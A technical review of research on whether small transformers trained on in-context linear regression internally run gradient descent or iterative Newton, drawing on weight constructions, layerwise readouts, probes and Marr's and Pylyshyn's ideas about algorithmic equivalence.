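# Evidence that a neural network implements an optimization algorithm

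## What it means to say that a network runs an optimization algorithm

An optimization algorithm is a procedure that searches for the values that make some quantity, usually an error, as small as possible. Engineers train neural networks with an optimization algorithm called gradient descent, which changes a network's weights in small steps until its predictions fit the training data. Since 2022, several research groups have claimed that some trained networks, once their weights are fixed, run an optimization algorithm of their own every time they process an input. These networks are transformers, the type used in today's large language models. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained to do linear regression.

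The claim drew attention in AI safety because of an older worry that training might produce a network that itself searches for outputs scoring well on some objective, and that this objective might differ from the one its designers intended. A transformer that fits a linear function to the examples in its input is a very mild case, with an objective fixed in its weights, but it would show that an optimizer can arise inside a trained network without anyone designing it.

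Two programs can produce the same answers through different internal steps, so a good score on a task is not enough to show that a network runs a particular algorithm. How much more evidence is needed depends on the claim.

### The transformer and the regression task

A transformer turns its input into a sequence of vectors, one per position, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, then adds a sum of information from those positions, weighted by the scores, to the current vector. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its result to the vector there. Because both parts add to the vector they receive, researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. After the last layer, a readout (here a linear map) turns the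 final vector into a prediction.

Large language models can pick up a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model shown "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" continues with "dog". Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, studied this with numbers instead of words. For each prompt, they drew a hidden weight vector w of 20 numbers at random, drew input vectors x₁, x₂, … of the same length, and computed the labels yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ. A transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters received x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and had to predict the label of a new x. Because each prompt had its own w, the transformer could infer it only from the examples in that prompt.

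The network learned to do this almost perfectly. With 20 examples, just enough to determine w, its squared error (divided by 20) was 0.02, and with 40 examples it was 0.0006. The benchmark is ordinary least squares (OLS), which chooses the weight vector with the smallest squared error on the examples, or the shortest such vector if there are several. With fewer than 20 examples, OLS can recover only the projection of w onto the directions that the examples cover. Garg and colleagues measured the gradient of the network's prediction with respect to the query and found that it pointed in almost exactly the same direction as this projection.

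A network that passes its input through its layers once must fit all the steps of an algorithm into that pass. The usual proposal is that successive layers correspond to successive steps. An iterative algorithm repeatedly adds corrections to an estimate, and the estimate after each step is called an iterate. A transformer layer also adds its output to its input, so perhaps the residual stream carries the estimate and each layer supplies a correction. Von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2022 that one layer performs one step of gradient descent. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, kept the correspondence between layers and steps but argued that the algorithm is iterative Newton.

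A network's layers correspond only loosely to the steps of an optimization algorithm. The layers of an ordinary transformer have separate weights, so a 12-layer network is at best a loop written out twelve times, and nothing in training forces the twelve copies to be identical. One layer also doesn't have to equal one step. Anyone who claims that a network runs an algorithm has to specify how many layers correspond to one step, or it is hard to say what would count against the claim.

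### Two algorithms with the same end point

Regression makes a good test case because one can write the candidate algorithms down exactly. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the example inputs, y the vector of their labels, and S = XᵀX. Along each of its main directions (its eigenvectors) S has an eigenvalue, which measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. The OLS solution is

w = S⁺Xᵀy,

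where S⁺ is the inverse of S, or the pseudo-inverse if the examples leave some directions uncovered.

Gradient descent (GD) never inverts anything. It starts from w₀ = 0 and repeatedly moves the estimate in the direction that lowers the squared error fastest:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + η(Xᵀy − Swₖ).

Here η is the step size. (Fu and colleagues divide the error by the number of examples n, so their step size is n times as large for the same update.) The gap to the OLS solution shrinks separately along each eigenvector. Each step multiplies the gap along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ.

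Iterative Newton works on the inverse itself. It holds a matrix Mₖ, an approximation to S⁺, and improves it by

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, with wₖ = MₖXᵀy.

The iteration converges because each step squares the remaining error, I − MₖS, as substituting the update shows. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001. The starting matrix is M₀ = αS, and any positive α below 2/‖SSᵀ‖ works. Fu and colleagues print α = 2/‖SSᵀ‖ itself, but with that value the error in the direction with the largest eigenvalue starts at −1, becomes 1 after one step, and stays there.

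A small problem with two examples illustrates the difference: x₁ = (1, 0) with label 1, and x₂ = (0, 0.447) with label 0.447. The OLS solution is w = (1, 1), and S has eigenvalues 1 and 0.2. The query is (1, 1), so the right answer is 2. With step size 0.5, GD multiplies the error by 0.5 per step in the first direction and by 0.9 in the second.

| GD steps | Error left, eigenvalue 1 | Error left, eigenvalue 0.2 | Prediction for the query |
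|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.940 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.656 | 1.281 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.430 | 1.566 |

After eight steps, GD has almost converged in the first direction but is only a little more than halfway there in the second, where it takes 44 steps to bring the error below 1 per cent. Iterative Newton, started from M₀ = S, begins with no error in the first direction and a 0.96 share of the error in the second. It is slow at first, with 0.849 left after two steps, slightly more than GD leaves, but after seven steps the share is 0.005.

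The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is 5 here. The number of steps GD needs is roughly proportional to the condition number, while the number Newton needs grows with the condition number's logarithm. Lowering the smallest eigenvalue from 0.2 to 0.02 increases GD's steps from 44 to 459 and Newton's from 7 to 14.

Both algorithms end at the OLS solution, so good performance alone can't show which one a network runs. A network that outputs 2 has solved the regression problem, but it could have done so with GD, Newton's method or a direct solver. An output of 1.566 is far more informative because it has the same error as GD after eight steps.

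### Three claims of increasing strength

Suppose an eight-layer network answers 1.566 and also matches eight steps of gradient descent on every other prompt anyone tries. We could then make three different claims about it.

The output claim is that the network gives the same outputs as the algorithm. The iterate claim adds that the network's intermediate values follow the algorithm's iterates, so that some readout recovers w₁ after the first layer, w₂ after the second, and so on. The causal claim adds that the network computes later values from earlier ones as the algorithm prescribes, for example w₅ from w₄ by the gradient descent update.

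A lookup table can satisfy the output claim and no other. For example, a table could store the answer that eight steps of gradient descent would give for each prompt in some large set. Its outputs would be right, but it would not contain the intermediate iterate w₄ anywhere, so the iterate claim would fail.

For real networks on this task, Garg and colleagues ruled out the simplest version of the lookup table. Their network was trained on about 32 million weight vectors. If it could only pick the best match among those, its error would have been around 0.2, but it was below 0.001. Another network, trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, reached a similar error, though the best match would have given about 0.5. The first network also did far better than a simple estimator that averages the products yᵢxᵢ, which is one step of GD from zero with step size 1/n. Outputs alone can therefore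 rule out some candidates, but every procedure that solves regression well remains possible.

A closed-form solver can compute GD's iterates on this problem with a formula, because after k steps each coordinate has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of the way to its final value. The program can therefore compute w₄ and w₅ separately from the data, without using w₄ to get w₅, and place each result in the matching layer. Every readout then recovers the right iterate at the right depth. The output claim and the iterate claim both hold, but the causal claim fails. Setting w₄ to zero leaves the output at 1.566, because no later computation uses w₄.

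A program that applies the GD update in a loop responds differently when w₄ is set to zero. Its last four steps then start from zero and get only as far as four steps can, so the answer drops to 1.281.

Researchers call this kind of tampering an intervention. They overwrite an intermediate value during a run and observe what follows. The philosopher David Chalmers used the same idea to define implementation in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. By his definition, a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The system must have states that can be labeled w₁ to w₈, and those states must also cause one another in the right pattern. Causal abstraction, a formal theory of interventions, provides a way to test this requirement.

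The intervention has to target the algorithm's state variable, though, which is the quantity it carries from one step to the next. This is the estimate wₖ in GD but the matrix Mₖ in iterative Newton, where wₖ is a by-product that no later step uses. Erasing w₄ in a faithful Newton program would therefore not change the final result, just as in the closed-form solver. A researcher who found no effect could conclude that the network does not run GD on that estimate, but not yet that it runs no iterative algorithm.

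### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's two kinds of equivalence

Cognitive scientists faced this problem decades earlier when studying brains. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels of understanding a machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because the rules we expect for combining prices (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not matter) define addition. The middle level covers how the register represents numbers and what algorithm it uses to add them. The bottom level covers its physical parts. The register's transistors may implement the same algorithm that a child uses to add on paper, working from right to left and carrying digits.

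In the regression task, ordinary least squares (OLS) belongs to the top level, gradient descent (GD) and iterative Newton to the middle, and the attention heads and weight matrices to the bottom. Marr stressed that the levels are only loosely connected, since a computation can usually be carried out by several algorithms, and an algorithm can usually be physically implemented in several ways. A network's excellent regression score is therefore evidence about the top level and doesn't settle whether the network uses GD or iterative Newton.

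Marr also had a real example from his work with Tomaso Poggio on how the brain might match the images from the two eyes. They published one algorithm for this computation in 1976 and another in 1979. Experiments on human perception counted against the first and supported the second. Marr thought experiments could distinguish between them because "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need.

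Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, distinguished weak from strong equivalence. A model is weakly equivalent to a mental process if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it does so by the same algorithm. Psychologists often complained that strong equivalence was out of reach because they can observe only behaviour. Pylyshyn replied that some observations of behaviour are outputs that a theory has to generate, while others, such as reaction times or what people report while thinking aloud, are evidence about the process behind those outputs.

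Pylyshyn's discussion of reaction time anticipates the case of the closed-form solver. Suppose a model computes an answer and also prints a prediction of how long a person would take to reach it. Pylyshyn held that even if the predictions are accurate, the model does not explain the times, because it calculates them as an extra output when they should follow from how it computes the answer. Similarly, if a network's layers contained the right iterates but the network never used them, the iterates would be an extra output and not part of how it computes its answer.

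To judge whether two processes run the same algorithm, which he called strong equivalence, Pylyshyn mainly compared how their amount of work varies with the input. A program that loops more often on longer inputs is not equivalent to a single operation that always takes the same time, even if their outputs always agree. He regarded agreement on this point as necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient. The comparison does not transfer directly to transformers, because a transformer of fixed depth uses the same number of layers on every prompt, easy or hard. By Pylyshyn's own rule, a sequence of steps without branches also counts as equivalent to one large operation with the same effect. Counting steps therefore cannot distinguish eight written-out steps of GD from a one-shot formula. Difficulty has to show up instead in the error that remains after the last layer, which is 0.0039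 in the easy direction of the example and 0.430 in the hard one.

Pylyshyn took evidence of intermediate states as proof that an operation breaks down into smaller steps, but he gave two warnings. People who think aloud leave steps out, so a state missing from their report is only weak evidence that it didn't occur. They also sometimes invent an account afterwards, so a state they report may have played no part in the operation. Both warnings also apply to intermediate states read out from a network's layers.

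Dawson's (2022) textbook, *What Is Cognitive Psychology*, still follows this arrangement, with a section on strong equivalence followed by sections on relative complexity, errors and intermediate states. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* raises a sharper objection, that evidence from processing times and verbal reports cannot decide between computational models unless the states those models postulate correlate with types of brain state. This condition is hard to check in a brain, but researchers can record every activation in a transformer and overwrite any of them, so they can look for the correlation and then test whether it matters.

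### What the stronger claims predict

The distinction between these claims matters in practice because the stronger ones support predictions about situations nobody has tried yet. Strictly speaking, an output claim established on one set of prompts only summarizes the network's outputs on those prompts.

Suppose we create new inputs by multiplying the first example and its label by 2.236, which raises the eigenvalue 1 to 5. The OLS solution does not change, so the right answer is still 2. But GD with step size 0.5 now multiplies the error in that direction by −1.5 at every step, so it overshoots further each time, and after eight steps its answer is about −24. A network that runs GD with this fixed step size should give the same answer. If it answers 2 instead, it either adapts its step size to the data or does something else, and the original claim needs to be revised. An exact OLS solver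 would still answer 2, while a lookup table would have no entry for the new inputs.

If a layer performs a GD update, running it again should perform another. In the example, eight more steps would take the prediction from 1.566 to 1.815. The closed-form solver has separate components for w₁ through w₈ but none for w₉, so there is no reason to expect that repeating its last layer would help. Whether a network improves with more passes than it had in training is therefore evidence about what its layers do. It also matters to anyone hoping to improve accuracy with extra computation.

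The predictions about altered intermediate values are the most specific. If a researcher overwrites w₄ with the correct solution (1, 1), a GD loop will stay there, because the correction Xᵀy − Sw is zero at the OLS solution, and the final answer becomes 2. If the researcher writes in some other vector, the update rule determines exactly where the last four steps will lead. The closed-form solver outputs 1.566 in every case. A program that runs GD but stores its working estimate somewhere other than where the researcher wrote will also output 1.566, so after a null result researchers should recheck the location before rejecting the algorithm.

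## Constructed weights and comparisons with trained weights

Researchers can show that a transformer is able to run an algorithm by writing down weights that make it do so. They can then train a network on the same task and check whether it learns similar weights. For gradient descent, both steps have worked best in the smallest case, a network with a single simplified attention layer.

### A layer that performs one step

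The construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) and differs from an ordinary transformer in two ways. First, each position holds an example's input and label together as one token (xᵢ, yᵢ). The query q gets the token (q, 0), with a zero in place of the label. Second, the attention is linear. Ordinary attention applies the softmax function to its relevance scores, which makes them positive and add up to one, while linear attention uses the raw scores.

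The matrices that compute the scores keep the input part of each token and delete the label, so the score between positions i and j is the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ. The matrix that selects what to pass on keeps only the label and reverses its sign. A last matrix multiplies the result by the step size η. Together they change each label to

yⱼ ← yⱼ − η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ),

where the sum runs over the examples and leaves out the query. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the N examples, so they write η/N.) Now Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is the same thing as Xᵀy, and the first iterate of GD from zero is w₁ = ηXᵀy. The layer therefore subtracts exactly w₁·xⱼ from each label. What remains is the residual, the part of the label that w₁ fails to explain. The query's slot starts at 0 and ends at −w₁·q, so the readout only has to reverse the sign to get the prediction.

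A second layer with the same weights performs the second step. One GD step from zero on the residuals gives ηXᵀ(y − Xw₁) = η(Xᵀy − Sw₁), which is the correction that takes w₁ to w₂. In the two-example problem from the previous section, with step size 0.5, the label slots change like this:

| Layers passed | Label slot of x₁ | Label slot of x₂ | Label slot of the query | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
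| 0 | 1 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.402 | −0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.362 | −0.940 | 0.940 |

The predictions match those of one and two steps of GD, but no token ever stores the weight vector w₁ = (0.5, 0.1). The network carries residuals from layer to layer, and the weight vector is only implicit, as the rate at which the prediction changes with the query. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023) calls this view of GD unnatural to work with. It does suit a transformer, because each layer adds to what each token already holds.

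The state variable in this network is the list of residuals, so a researcher who looked for a stored copy of wₖ to read or overwrite might find none, even though the network runs GD exactly.

### Comparing trained layers with the construction

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with 10 examples, each pairing an input of 10 numbers between −1 and 1 with a noise-free label. They generated new prompts at every training step. For comparison, they built a second layer from the construction and tuned its only free number, the step size, on 10,000 prompts.

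The two layers had the same loss, about 0.2. The match is informative because neither layer solves the task. Ten noiseless examples determine a 10-number weight vector, so OLS would make no error. One step of GD, even with the best step size, leaves about half the squared error of a network that always answers zero. The trained layer's average error therefore matched that of one GD step rather than that of OLS.

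They compared the two layers on another 10,000 prompts to see whether the trained layer also made the same errors as GD on each prompt. The predictions were almost the same. They also compared the sensitivities, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the query. For a linear layer, the sensitivity is the implicit weight vector. The trained layer's vector and GD's had a cosine similarity close to 1 and a distance close to zero, so they had nearly the same direction and length.

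The evidence so far concerns outputs, and von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged that the underlying algorithms could still differ, so they also compared the weights. The matrices can't be compared directly because different weights can compute the same function. The layer's output depends only on two matrix products, one that produces the scores and one that produces what the layer adds, and multiplying the first by any nonzero number while dividing the second by it leaves the output unchanged. After they corrected for this scale, the trained matrices looked like the constructed ones by eye. They also averaged the trained and constructed weights, and the averaged layer had the same loss as both. Averaging two networks that work differently usually produces one that performs badly, so this is further evidence that the weights match.

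The match with gradient descent depends on the training data. The layer did not match gradient descent when trained on one fixed set of 128 prompts, but the agreement was almost perfect with more than 2,048 prompts.

The match with GD also weakens as the network becomes more like an ordinary transformer. A single attention head with softmax could not reach the loss of one GD step, whatever learning rate or initial weights they tried. They attribute this to softmax giving each example a weight proportional to 1 plus its score when scores are small. GD needs only the score, so the constant 1 adds an error. A second head can subtract the constant, and two-headed layers did come much closer to GD. In the trained weights, the unwanted entries of the two heads had nearly opposite signs and almost vanished when summed. Even so, the two-headed layer had trouble matching GD's loss, and its sensitivities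 agreed with GD's less precisely than those of the linear layer. Layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each token's vector, also reduced performance and agreement with GD.

The construction also differs from ordinary transformers in putting each input and its label in a single token. When they come as separate tokens, as in Garg and colleagues' prompts, the construction needs an earlier layer to combine them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens. It matched one step of GD, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before its loss dropped, the first layer's output became strongly dependent on the neighbouring token, which is consistent with the first layer copying and the second performing the GD step. They could train this network only with softmax in the first layer.

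Networks with several linear layers did better than the same number of GD steps, and von Oswald and colleagues matched them instead with GD++, a variant that changes the inputs as well as the labels. Averaging the trained and constructed weights still worked when the layers shared one set of weights. With five separately trained layers, it usually raised the loss, because the scales of different layers affect one another and the simple correction is no longer enough. The weight comparison, the most direct evidence in the paper, therefore applies mainly to one layer or to one layer repeated.

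### Why one linear layer ends up at gradient descent

The one-layer result can be explained mathematically, without examining a trained network. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues proved in 2023 that the weights with the lowest training loss perform one step of preconditioned gradient descent. This method multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix before each step, so it can move further in some directions than in others. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma proved a similar result the same year. Fu and colleagues cite it but caution that deeper models can behave differently.

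A linear attention layer can only form sums of products of the numbers in the prompt. Whatever the weights are, the terms in its prediction that contain exactly one label add up to q·ΓXᵀy for some matrix Γ, which is the prediction after one step of GD from zero with preconditioner Γ. The remaining terms contain either no label or two labels. If the hidden weight vector w changes sign, all the labels and the right answer change sign too, but these terms stay the same. When w and −w are equally likely, these terms can therefore only increase the average error. The best layer sets them to zero, which leaves only the GD step.

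The best preconditioner depends on how the training inputs vary. Suppose they are Gaussian, with variance λ in some main direction and total variance T over all directions, and w is equally likely to point anywhere. Minimizing the expected error gives the step size

1 / ((1 + 1/N)λ + T/N)

for that direction, applied to the gradient averaged over N examples. If all d directions have variance 1, the step size is N/(N + d + 1) everywhere, which is plain GD. With many examples it approaches 1/λ, so the layer corrects for the typical shape of the data. But the correction is fixed in the weights. It cannot adapt to the matrix S of a particular prompt, as iterative Newton does.

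A proof about the lowest loss does not show that training reaches it. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett studied whether it does for one linear layer in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023). They analysed an idealized form of training, with infinitely small steps and unlimited prompts, and concluded that the trained network learns linear functions in context. They had to assume a particular kind of initial weights and left other random initializations to future work. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, the loss barely improved for a long time from some random initializations, then suddenly dropped to GD's level. A second attention head made training faster and more reliable.

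### How much a one-layer match shows

One objection is that a linear layer can express so few functions that a match with GD is weak evidence. The proof above makes this precise by showing that every useful function in the class is a step of preconditioned GD, so a successfully trained layer could hardly compute anything else. On this view, the experiment confirms that training worked, and the match with GD follows from the architecture and the data.

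The reply is that agreement does identify the function when the class is this small. With inputs of 10 numbers, the layer's behaviour depends on 120 adjustable numbers, and nearly all settings of them give something other than plain GD. Since the prediction is a polynomial in the entries of the prompt, two layers that agree exactly on enough random prompts agree on every prompt. In a large softmax network, by contrast, many different functions are consistent with a cosine similarity of 0.95 or even 0.99 on typical prompts.

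Both sides are right, I think one could say, about different claims, and the reply settles only the output claim.

A single step has no intermediate iterates, so the iterate claim and the causal claim don't apply to it. Von Oswald and colleagues also point out that one GD step from zero is the same calculation as kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that averages the examples' labels, weighting each by how similar its example is to the query. They consider that view too limited because it no longer holds once several layers revise the labels in turn. Evidence for GD as an iterative procedure therefore has to come from deeper networks, where the comparison of weights is weakest.

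### When the starting point is not zero

The proof assumed that w and −w are equally likely. Garg, Fu, von Oswald and their colleagues all drew w from a distribution centred on zero, so their experiments satisfy this assumption. *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens without it.

If the hidden weight vectors cluster around some vector w₀, a sensible GD procedure would start from w₀, and its prediction would contain the term w₀·q, which depends only on the query. Linear attention cannot produce this term, because everything it adds to the query's token involves the examples. The construction handles this by assuming that the query's label slot starts at −w₀·q, but in the experiments that slot always starts at zero.

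The two-example problem shows how much the results can differ. If GD starts from (1, 1), which is the OLS solution, the residuals are zero and GD correctly predicts 2. A layer with the constructed weights for that starting point also computes residuals of zero, so it adds nothing to the query's slot and predicts 0 if the slot started at zero.

Xie and colleagues conclude that whether the equivalence holds depends on the initial value in the query's slot. When the average weight vector was not zero, adding a trainable initial guess to the layer restored the match with GD. This narrows the one-layer finding considerably, because the finding depends partly on a value the experimenters chose. The dependence is less of a problem for ordinary transformers, whose feed-forward parts process the query's token separately and could supply the guess.

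### A construction for iterative Newton

A construction alone does not show what trained networks do, because constructions exist for rival algorithms. For example, Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can perform k iterations of Newton's method. The first three layers set up the starting matrix M₀, each of the next k layers performs one iteration, and the last five turn the result into a prediction.

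This network also stores its state variable, the current matrix M, only implicitly, with each position holding xₜ and Mxₜ. The attention part adds −½MSMxₜ to Mxₜ, and the feed-forward part doubles the sum to give 2Mxₜ − MSMxₜ, which is exactly the Newton update applied to xₜ. Unlike the GD construction, which updates the labels and leaves the inputs unchanged, this one updates a transformed copy of the inputs and doesn't use the labels until the end.

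The trained network cannot be using this exact construction. The construction uses eight layers for setup and readout, which would leave only four iterations in a 12-layer network, but Fu and colleagues found that the last layers of their trained 12-layer network best match about 21 iterations. The proof also uses a different kind of attention, in which each position can attend to all the others and a simpler function replaces softmax. The theorem shows only that a transformer of moderate depth could run Newton's method. The evidence that trained networks do something similar comes from the predictions of their successive layers.

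*Learning without training* puts the general point well.

This 2025 paper shows that a simplified model can reproduce one step of GD on an implicit set of weights, and calls the result an existence proof that the model has the capacity for GD. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from a construction. It proves that a multi-layer transformer can run preconditioned GD from any starting point, then argues that one can look for the best parameters of the GD process without working out those of the trained transformer. This argument holds only if training ends at weights that behave like the constructed ones, which the construction cannot show.

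### A solver without iterations

Not every construction is iterative. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, built a two-layer transformer that calculates the OLS answer directly. The task has a single input variable and an intercept. If the examples have means x̄ and ȳ, the inputs have variance V, and inputs and labels have covariance C, then the OLS prediction for a query u is

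ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄).

Linear attention can only multiply and add, so it can't directly divide by V. GD avoids division by taking many small steps. Hagiwara's construction instead uses layer normalization, which divides each token's vector by the standard deviation of its entries, an idea from Akyürek and colleagues. The first layer subtracts the means. The second layer fills a token with two large entries, V and −V, and two tiny ones that carry C(u − x̄). The large entries determine the standard deviation almost entirely, so normalization divides the tiny entries by a fixed multiple of V.

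For example, suppose V is 2 and the number to be divided by V is 3, stored as 0.003. The vector (2, 0.003, −0.003, −2) has a standard deviation of 1.414, and dividing 0.003 by it gives 0.00212. That is 3/2 times a constant known in advance, which the readout can remove.

Hagiwara then trained 10 networks of this size with the OLS prediction as the target, adding a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. If a network divides in the way described, the number its second normalization divides by should rise and fall with V. The correlation between the reciprocals of the two exceeded 0.9 in only two of the 10 runs. It was 0.51 in the most accurate run and 0.10 in another accurate run. Hagiwara concludes that some of the networks must have learned a different solution.

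The follow-up, Hagiwara's *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), keeps the query out of the sums over the examples, which makes the construction more exact. Again two of 10 runs had correlations above 0.9, and this time one of them was also the most accurate. But two runs with correlations of 0.46 and 0.35 were slightly more accurate than the run with the highest correlation, 0.99. A high correlation shows only that the divisor follows V. Testing whether the answer depends on the divisor would require changing the divisor during a run.

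Hagiwara also showed that the output of the most accurate run fits the OLS formula almost perfectly. This is weak evidence about the network's method, because the network was trained to match OLS predictions and any accurate solver would fit the formula. For example, four steps of GD with the best step size Hagiwara tried gave an average squared error of 0.000061, against 0.000058 for the trained network. GD does well on this task because each prompt has 50 inputs from the same distribution and V is usually close to 1, so one step size suits nearly every prompt. Prompts with widely varying V would distinguish the two methods better.

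Hagiwara argues that a two-layer network is probably too small for four steps of GD, because the GD construction in the first paper uses three layers for two steps. But a construction only gives an upper limit on the number of layers an algorithm needs, and someone may find a more compact one. For Newton's method, Giannou and colleagues gave a construction with 13 layers per iteration, and Fu and colleagues later reduced that to one.

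## Matching intermediate-layer readouts to the algorithm's iterates

Researchers don't need to understand a deep network's weights to test whether its successive layers correspond to successive steps of an algorithm. They can extract a prediction from every layer and compare it with the algorithm's predictions after one step, two steps and so on. This comparison is the main evidence for Fu and colleagues' view that transformers solve regression by something like iterative Newton.

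### A prediction from every layer

Fu and colleagues trained a transformer with 12 layers and eight attention heads per layer on the task of Garg and colleagues, with inputs of 20 numbers and up to 40 examples per prompt. The network makes its prediction only after the last layer. To get a prediction from an earlier layer, they froze the network's weights and trained a new linear readout on that layer's vectors. They trained the readouts to predict the true label, not to match GD or Newton's method. Each prompt yielded 12 predictions, one per layer, which became more accurate with depth.

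They compared the predictions with an algorithm's iterates in two ways. The similarity of errors uses a whole prompt. The network predicts the second label from one example, the third from two examples, and so on up to 40 examples. Subtracting the true labels gives a list of 40 errors, and the algorithm produces its own list from the same examples. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists,

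cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖),

averaged over many random prompts. It is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when they are unrelated.

To measure the similarity of induced weights, the researchers keep the examples fixed and find the weight vector that best reproduces a layer's predictions across many queries. They then take the cosine similarity between this vector and the algorithm's wₖ, and average it over prompt lengths and prompts.

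Both scores require choosing which iterate to compare with each layer. For each layer, Fu and colleagues chose the step at which the algorithm scored highest and called it the best-matching step. If the best-matching step increases linearly from layer to layer, the network and the algorithm converge at the same rate. They checked this interpretation on known algorithms. Newton's method gave a straight line when matched against itself and an exponential curve when matched against gradient descent.

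### Three Newton iterations per layer

For gradient descent, Fu and colleagues list similarity-of-errors scores for step 1 and then for every 50th step up to 1,300.

| Layer | Best-matching Newton iteration | Score | Best-matching GD step among those listed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.920 | 1 | 0.954 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 | 0.870 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.923 | 50 | 0.831 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.927 | 50 | 0.905 |
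| 6 | 10 | 0.954 | 50 | 0.946 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.980 | about 200 | 0.974 |
| 8 | 16 to 19 | 0.988 | 400 to 1,000 | 0.982 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.993 | 900 or more | 0.986 |
| 12 | 21 | 0.994 | about 1,250 | 0.987 |

From layer 3 to layer 9, the matching iteration of Newton's method rises from 2 to 20, or three iterations per layer. It then stops rising because both the network and Newton's method have nearly reached the OLS solution. The matching number of GD steps increases by more at each successive layer. In a second heatmap, with GD steps on a logarithmic scale, the matches form a straight line, so the growth is roughly exponential.

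GD needs hundreds of steps in this experiment, even though the inputs varied equally in all directions, because a prompt with about 20 examples barely determines 20 weights. The matrix S of such a prompt typically has a condition number in the thousands.

The scores hardly separate the two algorithms. At the last layer, Newton's method scores higher on errors (0.994 against 0.987), but GD scores higher on induced weights (0.978 against 0.974), where it has been slightly ahead since layer 6. The case against GD therefore rests on the number of steps. Between layers 7 and 8, the network makes as much progress as GD does in at least 200 steps, while a layer in von Oswald and colleagues' construction performs only one. No one has proposed a way for a single layer to perform hundreds of plain GD steps.

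The exponential gap arises because the two algorithms raise the powers of S at different rates. Every estimate in both is a sum of powers of S applied to Xᵀy. The highest power grows by one with each step of GD, but roughly doubles with each step of Newton's method, from 1 to 3 to 7 to 15. GD therefore needs exponentially more steps to match a network that keeps pace with Newton's method.

Fu and colleagues then made the problem harder for GD. They drew inputs with a variance of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half, which gives a condition number of 100. They chose new directions for every prompt so that no preconditioner fixed in the weights could help. The last layers still matched about 21 Newton iterations, while GD needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The middle layers advanced more iterations per layer than in the first experiment, with layers 4 to 7 matching Newton iterations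 5, 9, 13 and 18.

This rules out plain gradient descent with a fixed step size and a modest number of steps per layer, at least for these networks. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method, because another fast algorithm might produce the same straight line.

### An LSTM as a comparison

Fitting a readout to each layer might make any network trained on regression appear to improve layer by layer. To check, Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM with 10 layers and 5.3 million parameters. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. A readout fitted to its first layer predicted as well as the full network, so there was no layerwise improvement to compare with an algorithm's iterates. The transformer's layerwise improvement is therefore a property of that network and not just a product of the readouts.

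The LSTM also made larger errors than the transformer. Its accuracy resembled that of Newton's method after only five iterations, but a further experiment showed that the resemblance was superficial. When the query repeated one of the 20 examples the LSTM had been given, the LSTM did better on recent examples than on early ones, while five iterations of Newton's method did equally well on both.

Online gradient descent, which updates its estimate after each new example using only that example, describes the LSTM better than Newton's method does. On the similarity of errors, the LSTM scored 0.954 with online gradient descent and 0.920 with Newton's method, while the transformer scored 0.806 with online gradient descent and 0.991 with Newton's method. The ranking is informative, but two methods can evidently score 0.920 without being very similar.

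### Decoding the ingredients of the solution

Many internal states could produce the same prediction, because a prediction is a single number per query. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) looked inside the network for two vectors that a regression algorithm might compute on the way to a prediction. These were the moment vector Xᵀy, which is the first GD iterate up to a factor of the step size, and the OLS weight vector.

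Akyürek and colleagues froze a transformer trained on regression with four-dimensional inputs, then trained probes to recover each target vector from its activations. They trained a separate probe for each target, layer and number of examples. Each probe took a weighted average of the activations at different positions in the prompt, using learned weights that did not depend on the prompt's content. It then passed the average through either a linear map or a neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units.

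Akyürek and colleagues could decode both the moment vector and the OLS weights accurately from deep layers but not from the input layer. The moment vector became readable around layer 7 and the OLS weights around layer 12. Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones for both targets, although a linear probe would be enough in their constructions. They report the accuracies only as curves, so the accuracies can be ranked but not compared exactly.

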